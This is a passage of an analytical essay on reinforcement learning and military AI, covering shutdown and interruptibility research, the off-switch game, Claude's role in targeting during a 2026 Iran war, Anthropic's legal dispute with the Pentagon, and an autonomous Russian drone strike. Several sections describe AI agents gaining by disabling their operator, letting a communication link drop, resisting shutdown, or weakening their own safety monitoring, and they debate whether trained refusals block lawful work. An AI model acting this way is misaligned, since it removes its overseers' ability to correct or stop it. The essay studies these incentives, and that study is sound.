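*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) discusses a more extreme design, an AI that aims to be shut down. Such an AI would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious. It seems more serious in a weapon, which could easily prompt a shutdown by threatening someone. But it isn't always bad for a machine to invite a veto. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that agents avoid causing shutdown requests, because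 an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage one. Similarly, an operator would want a drone to ask for a second look at a doubtful target.

The agent is indifferent to vetoes only if the reward for each one is exactly 9 points, and the designers have to get that number right for every target. If a headwind raises the deduction for each attack to 2 points, the agent earns 83 points with the operator and 80 without, so it gains from vetoes again. If the deduction falls to half a point, the agent earns 93.5 points with the operator and 95 without, so it gains by removing the operator.

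Even a perfectly indifferent agent has no reason to preserve the veto. If the drone loses 1 point by climbing high enough to keep radio contact, it earns 89 in contact and 90 out of contact, so it will let the link drop, though it has no incentive to attack the tower. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, leaving the problem "wide-open".

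### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked instead how to keep an agent from learning about interruptions at all. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owners wanted the outdoor work done and interrupted it only to keep it dry.

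Their remedy requires an interruption to temporarily override the agent's own action, rather than appear to the agent as an event in the world. It also requires the learning rule to value each action as if the agent will be free to choose its later actions.

Q-learning, the method in the example of the five squares, already does this. Its update uses the best estimate from the next square, whatever the agent does there. A related method called Sarsa uses the move the agent actually makes, so if an operator forces a bad move, the resulting loss affects its estimates.

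Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with a very small problem. An agent can stay in one place and earn 0.9 per step, or go to a second place and earn 1 per step. With a discount of 0.5, the two options are worth

staying: 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8

going: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

If the operator interrupts at least half of the agent's steps in the second place, and the agent loses the reward for those steps, going there is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay where the operator never interrupts, while Q-learning still prefers the second place, however often the operator interrupts. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" in this sense, and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change to its update. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in any deterministic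 computable world. This is a counterexample to the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent is bound to resist interruption.

The theorem implies that a Q-learning agent controlling Hamilton's drone would value the mission at 100 with or without the operator, because its estimates leave out vetoes. It would therefore gain nothing by attacking the operator. This holds only if the engineers build the veto as an override. If their simulator treats a veto as a refused launch request that earns no points, the agent's estimates will include refusals, and it will again value the mission at 70 with the operator and 100 without.

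The proofs also need strong assumptions. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often, and it must be able to get from any situation to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. The second assumption fails on a battlefield, where a dead operator can't be restored for the next run as in a simulator. Designers must also make the button fail sometimes during training, because an agent that is stopped every time may never learn the value of the interrupted action. The guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether it could be extended easily to methods that adjust the policy directly, which include common ways of training language models.

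They also assume that the designers have written a correct reward function. The one in Hamilton's story is incorrect, because it rewards the drone for destroying sites that the operator has some reason to spare. A safely interruptible drone would never learn that reason, so it would propose the same three sites every day and rely on the operator to refuse them.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

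Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, treat the human's veto as information. In their game, a robot can act at once without asking the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot tries to maximize value for the human but is unsure what the human values. The human allows a proposed action only if it is worth taking.

Suppose the drone's estimates give a 70% chance that a strike is worth +10 to the operator and a 30% chance that it is worth −20, because the vehicle may be an ambulance. If it strikes at once, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it waits, the operator allows the good strike and stops the bad one, so it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is better by 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general rule, with U for the value of the action:

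gain from waiting = the smaller of P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

In the example these are 7 and 6. Neither can be negative, so a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Real operators make mistakes. If the operator makes the wrong call with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is still better than striking at once as long as the operator is wrong less than 46% of the time. But if the drone estimates a 99% chance that the strike is good, striking at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so striking at once is better if the operator is wrong more than 2% of the time. If the drone is certain that the strike is good, any chance of operator error makes waiting worse than striking at once.

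The drone in Hamilton's story is in that situation. Its fixed score of 10 points per site leaves no uncertainty about the value of destroying one, so every veto is a mistake by that measure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic operator, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² × (how steeply approval rises with value) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

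The first term shrinks when the robot is confident or when the human's decisions have little to do with the value of the action. The paper's example of the second case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't just make the robot doubt everything, because more doubt than the evidence supports makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between.

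Later work has mostly criticized the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and human error, and called the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the original argument requires the robot to be trying to serve the human's interests already, which nobody knows how to guarantee. This objection seems to me the most important one for weapons, because an air force that could give a drone that goal would have solved most of its problem before considering an off switch.

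Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human is also the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. A drone has its own cameras and may see things that the operator can't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that such private information can lead even an agent with the right aims to resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a small set of values that guarantees corrigibility in a one-round version of Garber's game. Its definitions cover whether the off switch still works, something the indifferent drone had no reason to care about.

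### What the designers control

Many engineers who heard Hamilton's story thought no competent team would build such a system. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reported that experts in defense and AI were all very skeptical. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks outright, for instance with a geofence. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that aircraft always carry a second computer, programmed with older methods, that can "pull the plug" when the first one does something strange.

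The skeptics are right that the scoring alone does not produce an attack. An agent can learn to remove its operator only if the simulator lets it affect the operator or the communications link, and only if a strike the operator would have vetoed still earns points. If neither condition held in training and the engineers then froze the policy, the agent cannot learn to do this on a mission. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent could not have learned it, because its simulator contained one enemy aircraft and no one to give orders.

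Designers can remove the second condition by rewarding only strikes that the operator has approved. The drone then scores 70 points if it obeys and nothing if it removes the operator. This rule is much better than the 50-point penalty because nobody has to list the ways of silencing an operator. But if the drone chooses which images the operator sees, the rule gives it a new incentive to choose the ones that get all ten strikes approved, which would score 100 points. An operator with a few seconds per target may not notice.

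The rule also has a military drawback. A drone that needs approval for every strike can't attack when it loses contact, so an enemy can disarm it by jamming the radio. Armed forces will therefore want drones that can attack without a link. But if a drone may attack without a link, losing contact can earn it points, and the designers must again rely on penalties or a hard block.

Hard blocks work well for the operator's building and the tower, because the designers know where they are, but less well for a general system that can reach its goal by routes nobody listed. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened the company's own safety monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company had no satisfying explanation, so it is not known what part reinforcement learning played.

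If a real drone did what Hamilton described, the responsibility gap would be smaller than it seems from the story. An investigator could trace who chose the scoring rule, who put the operator in the simulator and who let vetoed strikes earn points. Those people could hardly say that no one had foreseen the result, since Armstrong described the incentive in 2010 and the Air Force's chief of AI testing called such an outcome plausible in 2023.

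## Language models in military targeting

In the Iran war of 2026, US forces attacked targets with help from software that reportedly included Claude, a language model that the American company Anthropic trained partly by reinforcement learning. There is no public evidence that anyone rewarded Claude for choosing targets well, or that it learned anything from the strikes. Claude's training matters here because it influences which requests the model refuses.

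### Refusals learned from feedback

Developers usually start by having people compare two answers to the same request. A second program, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

so a refusal that scores 2 points more than a helpful answer should win about 88% of comparisons. The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Sometimes another AI makes the comparisons by applying written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. If the raters or the principles favor refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse. If they favor helping an officer plan an air strike, it learns to help. Whoever writes the principles or instructs the raters therefore sets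 an ethical limit for everyone who later uses the model.

This limit is loose because the model has learned a tendency from examples and can only respond to what the user shows it. An analyst may ask it to sort a table of coordinates by priority without mentioning what the coordinates are for.

Companies also set limits by contract. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: the training, software that monitors use and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. National security agencies have a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for military work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance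 of Americans, but the court found that this policy is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, reportedly included Claude. An earlier form of Maven was helping to find targets in February 2024, when US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said computer vision, which normally involves no reinforcement learning, had helped identify those targets.

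By 2026 Maven did much more. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also worked out which unit was best placed to strike a given target, and suggested the direction of attack and the munitions.

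The Iran war began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder's figure counts suggestions rather than strikes, and it does not show how many suggestions officers accepted, or whether Claude found new targets or only ranked ones that analysts had already listed.

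On that first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Estimates of the total dead range from 150 to 175. President Trump told reporters on March 7 that the attack was "done by Iran". The next day, ProPublica reports, Bellingcat's open-source investigators authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

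The building had once been part of a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that a fence had separated the building from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. Signs that the building was no longer military had therefore been available online for about nine years.

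News organizations have given different accounts of why nobody acted on those signs. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relayed a New York Times report that the military's inquiry would probably blame outdated targeting data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the early speculation about AI wrong. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share information with each other.

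*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since it was only one of four contributing factors.

Most of these accounts are compatible. An old record may have called the building military, and software may then have quickly carried the record into a strike plan before anyone checked it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar argument, that AI can amplify existing failures even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. US forces have also made such mistakes without language models. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon,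 Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and another in the country in 2021 that killed 10 civilians.

No published evidence shows that Claude, or any other model, proposed the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). His lack of knowledge is plausible, because the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. Anthropic's training shapes Claude's refusals, but for the same reason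 the company cannot check how they work in war.

The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike on November 26, according to Newsweek. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had demanded their release (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The military presumably has most of what investigators would need to establish what part the software played: the history of the target's entry in the database, the date of the images on screen, and the names of the people who approved the target.

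### One target every 86 seconds

Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, Defense One reports. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. The time available for each depends on how many teams share the work:

| Teams working around the clock | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

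The real staffing is unknown, and these figures also assume that the teams approved every target on the day of the attack. That is unlikely, because officers probably reviewed many of the opening targets in the weeks before a planned war. Haste on February 28 may therefore have had little to do with Minab. Even 29 minutes would be enough for someone assigned to the task to check a recent satellite image.

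Faster software can also produce more targets than people can verify. Admiral Charles Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helps planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Suppose a team working around the clock needs three hours to prepare a target, and another person needs half an hour to verify it. The team prepares eight targets a day, which take four hours to verify. If software cuts preparation to one minute, the team can produce 1,440 targets a day, which take 720 hours to verify, or 30 people on duty at all times. An armed force that buys the software without hiring those people has to verify less carefully or leave most of the new targets unused. Defense One concludes from Minab that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate it. The reported staffing cuts would have made the shortage of human review worse.

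### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted the aid.

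Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and the very experienced ones about 46%.

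In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them more severe. If the same holds for targeting, giving officers more time would reduce the severity of such errors but not their frequency.

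None of these experiments involved approving air strikes, and targeting officers have lawyers and formal procedures that a student in a simulator does not. But the officers' task is harder in one respect. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them, but an officer could have studied a ten-year-old image of Minab for an hour and still approved the strike, because checking helps only if it brings in information that the machine did not use.

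Even a low error rate can also produce many wrong targets. If 2% of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 46% of those 20 errors let about 11 through. The true error rate is not public. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old and concern recognizing objects in images, which was probably not the problem at Minab, where the building's use had changed.

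Armed forces could test how many targeting errors their human reviewers catch. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could insert false targets in the same way, with a block that stops any of them from reaching a pilot. Without such a test, it is hard to judge whether human approval amounts to meaningful control, a standard that governments are still debating at the UN.

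### The terms Anthropic refused

The day before the war began, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. The order followed a dispute that began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

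Amodei's reasons differed between the two uses, according to the Northern District of California's order. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

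Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

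On the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The phase-out period explains how Claude could still have been running in Maven when the bombing started the next day.

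### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation with a preliminary injunction on March 26. The government appealed, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief in the Washington case. In that case, the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the second designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

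Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it due process, and had no legal basis for barring contractors from unrelated business with it. The Pentagon's main technical argument had also weakened. The Pentagon had warned in an internal memo that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation, or that the model might "drift", but Lin found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down. Claude Gov is like a frozen policy in this respect. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it.

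A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain.

The difference lies partly in the wording of the statutes. The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the one in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. An American company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks fits the second definition much more easily. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling rather than on what Congress said about the threats it had in mind.

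The two courts also described the model differently. Lin stressed that the disputed terms existed only in the contract, while the D.C. Circuit stressed the training, noting that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one known case, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin found that the agency had been using the commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

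Anthropic's training shaped what Claude would refuse, but the company had also agreed with the Pentagon on terms that the training did not enforce. The D.C. Circuit was reasonable to worry that a trained refusal could occur at a bad moment, since no one can list in advance every request that will trigger one. But any language model trained on feedback carries that risk, including models from companies that accept all lawful uses. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the remaining question was whether the government trusted Anthropic.

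On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought in late November that a rehearing was likely.

### What OpenAI and Google allow

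OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In March OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the Northern District of California's order quotes.

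The clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because its limit depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. Supporters of the government's position would see that as a merit, since officials answerable to voters then decide where the limit lies.

Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. The revised principles call for "appropriate human oversight" and refer to international law and human rights, but do not rule out weapons.

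### Who should set the limit

The government's case is mainly about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a military budget, but neither can remove the head of a software company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April decision that the president and the Pentagon should control military operations, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

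Conditions set by suppliers also raise practical problems. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, stated in court papers that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time to request exceptions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. No commander could accept making such calls while missiles were in the air. If five suppliers each set their own conditions, an officer using a system built from all five would also have to know all of those conditions.

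Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability. A product can perform badly at a lawful use, and its maker often knows this first. An engine manufacturer that refuses to certify an engine above a certain altitude is not seen as taking command of the air force. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding how these models behave and fail. He also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

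The argument from reliability supports the limit on autonomous weapons much better than the limit on surveillance. The Pentagon could test whether Claude can pick targets reliably without a person, and if later models passed, Anthropic's stated reason for that limit would no longer apply. Whether the law protects Americans well enough from AI surveillance is a political judgment. A company, like a citizen, may decline to take part on the basis of that judgment, but Congress can settle the question for every supplier at once.

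Much of the dispute was also about whether the Pentagon should forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors, and Anthropic accepted that private companies do not make military decisions. A government can reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere without imposing such a ban. But relying on individual suppliers to set limits gives little protection to the people a weapon might kill, because the Pentagon needs only one company that will agree to its terms.

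## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike and the question of who is responsible

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Nobody was steering it. Ukrainian investigators concluded that its operators had programmed it to fly to that gas station and had let its software choose what to hit there. Nothing published so far shows that anyone trained the software with reinforcement learning.

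Philosophers have argued since 2004 that a learning machine could kill people and no one could fairly be blamed for it. The strike is one of the first real cases for testing that argument.

### The wreckage

Kramer's New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military commanders and a forensic team that had examined debris from this attack and others in the city. The drone was a Molniya, a simple aircraft made of foam and plywood. The model originally cost about $300, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Meduza's summary of the Times investigation, *NYT* (2026), reports that the drone flew in a group of about six. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting.

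The investigators found that the drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, so they could see stored pictures of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object it had learned to recognize and attack, such as propane tanks. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but resellers offer it widely, so contract terms like the ones Anthropic put to the Pentagon could hardly have kept it out of the drones.

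Everyone who examined the wreckage works for or alongside one side in the war. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the photographs, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but weaker evidence that the drone chose a target, because a drone can also fly to preset coordinates without one. The conclusion that it chose a target rests mostly on the code, which no outside expert is reported to have examined. Kramer writes that the drone's exact target was "most likely" propane tanks.

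According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building near the station and blew up there without reaching a tank. So a steering failure may have killed the three people, and the software's choice of target may have had little to do with their deaths. A drone with preset coordinates and poor steering could have killed them in the same way.

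It is also uncertain whether this was the first such case. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) likewise reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But the CSIS study says Russia has kept deploying the V2U, probably a fully autonomous drone, "despite resulting civilian casualties". The accounts would be consistent if those casualties were injuries rather than deaths.

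### Object recognition

*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes the recovered software as object recognition. Developers normally build such software by supervised learning. The V2U carries the same Nvidia computer and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used object-recognition network that finds objects in an image and marks where they are.

With earlier Molniyas, according to CSIS, an operator locked onto a target and the software followed that patch of contrast in the camera picture without classifying it. With a Molniya that can look for propane tanks by itself, the operator no longer needs to see the target.

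One remark leaves open the possibility that the developers used reinforcement learning. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kushnikov may have meant that developers generated artificial pictures of gas stations and labeled the tanks in them, which would be supervised learning. Or they may have trained a policy to approach targets in a simulator and rewarded it for hits, which would be reinforcement learning. The first reading fits the recovered software better, but the second is possible. The steering could also be conventional code that keeps the target in the center of the picture.

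Learning during use is much less likely, because a drone that explodes on arrival cannot learn from the result, and without a transmitter it cannot send back its sensor data.

Ukraine had tried something similar two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer described sending ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware quotes the manufacturer's chief executive, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". He also said that nobody could watch the drones' video. The death toll must therefore come from what people found out afterwards. It is not known how the developers trained the drones.

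There is little doubt about who was responsible for those deaths, even though no human picked out either soldier. The people who launched the drones wanted them to kill whoever was in that area, and the drones did. Responsibility would be harder to assign if the drones had killed a medic or a farmer instead.

### Matthias on control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose how to act on them.

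With a conventional machine, someone is always responsible for what it does. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and the operator decides when to use it. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behavior depends partly on its experience. The manufacturer did not write what the machine has learned and often cannot read it, since a neural network stores it as a mass of numbers. Matthias describes the programmer as handing some control to the environment in which the machine learns. The operator does not gain this control, so for some of the machine's actions, nobody has enough control to be blamed fairly. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that society faces a gap that the usual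 ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Reinforcement learning is an especially clear case for Matthias, because the system explores while it is in use. This lets it adapt to changing conditions, but nobody can fully verify a policy that keeps changing. Even if there is a mathematical proof that the system will eventually behave well, it has to make mistakes on the way. Those mistakes are part of the method, so it would be wrong to treat each one as a programmer's error.

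Matthias's account of reinforcement learning accurately describes systems that keep learning in use, but engineers usually freeze the policies they train for aircraft. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent, for example, did all its exploring in a simulator. Developers still cannot tell how a frozen policy will behave by reading its parameters, but they can run it ten thousand times, count the failures and decide whether to release it. They have therefore lost less control than Matthias's account implies.

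Another problem with the argument is that people can be responsible for outcomes they could not predict. A driver who shuts both eyes for ten seconds on a busy street cannot predict who will be hit, or whether anyone will be, but this does not create a responsibility gap. Matthias's conclusion holds only if the maker could not have foreseen even the general kind of harm, or took reasonable care to prevent it.

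### Sparrow on weapons

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signaled their surrender. The machine does this for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. If a human pilot had done the same, the pilot would be tried for war crimes.

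Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. If the programmers warned the military that the machine could attack the wrong people, the military accepted the risk. If the decision instead came from what the machine learned after the programmers handed it over, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commander seems a better candidate, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But an artillery officer's orders determine where the shell is supposed to go. The more a machine decides for itself, the less the commander's orders determine, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible for the result. Sparrow thinks the machine itself could be responsible only if it made sense to punish it, which would require that it could suffer.

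Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to fully control them but are not mature enough to bear full responsibility. Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths in war, so using a weapon is wrong if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow's argument depends on a highly independent machine. One could reply that no such machine will exist for a long time, or that once it does, it might be able to bear some responsibility itself. Sparrow is worried about machines in between, which are independent enough for his argument to apply but cannot bear responsibility. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to fall well short even of those. It had no reasons for attacking gas stations, and if the investigators are right, it decided only which object in its camera picture looked most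 like a propane tank.

### The people behind the drone

The developer is hard to identify. CSIS traces the Molniya to civilian engineers and volunteers working in garages. The Russian state later paid for mass production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of it. Somebody else may have written the recognition software. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes an unrelated project, but it shows who such developers can be. A small group of freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, including a classifier that sorted targets into friendly and enemy and had a "person" category. Eight of the group's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work. The developers said Russian state bodies were funding them, but Anthropic could not verify this.

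These obstacles are practical. Whoever decided that the Molniya should look for propane tanks had full control over that decision. Matthias's argument applies, at most, to the recognition software's errors. It applies less clearly to the crash, because any developer of a drone for use in a city would expect it to encounter buildings. The developers were careless if they didn't test how it flew around buildings, and they knew about the danger if they did test this and found that it often crashed.

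Nvidia is a much weaker candidate. It sold a general-purpose computer that students and startups also buy, and it is not reported to have known about this use.

Local air defense officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centers. Nobody outside the Russian military seems to know why it chose those targets. Someone in command selected them, and someone decided to test an unproven weapon in a city whose residents had not agreed to the trial. According to Meduza, Ukraine says the tests had been going on since May, which would have left two months to notice failures.

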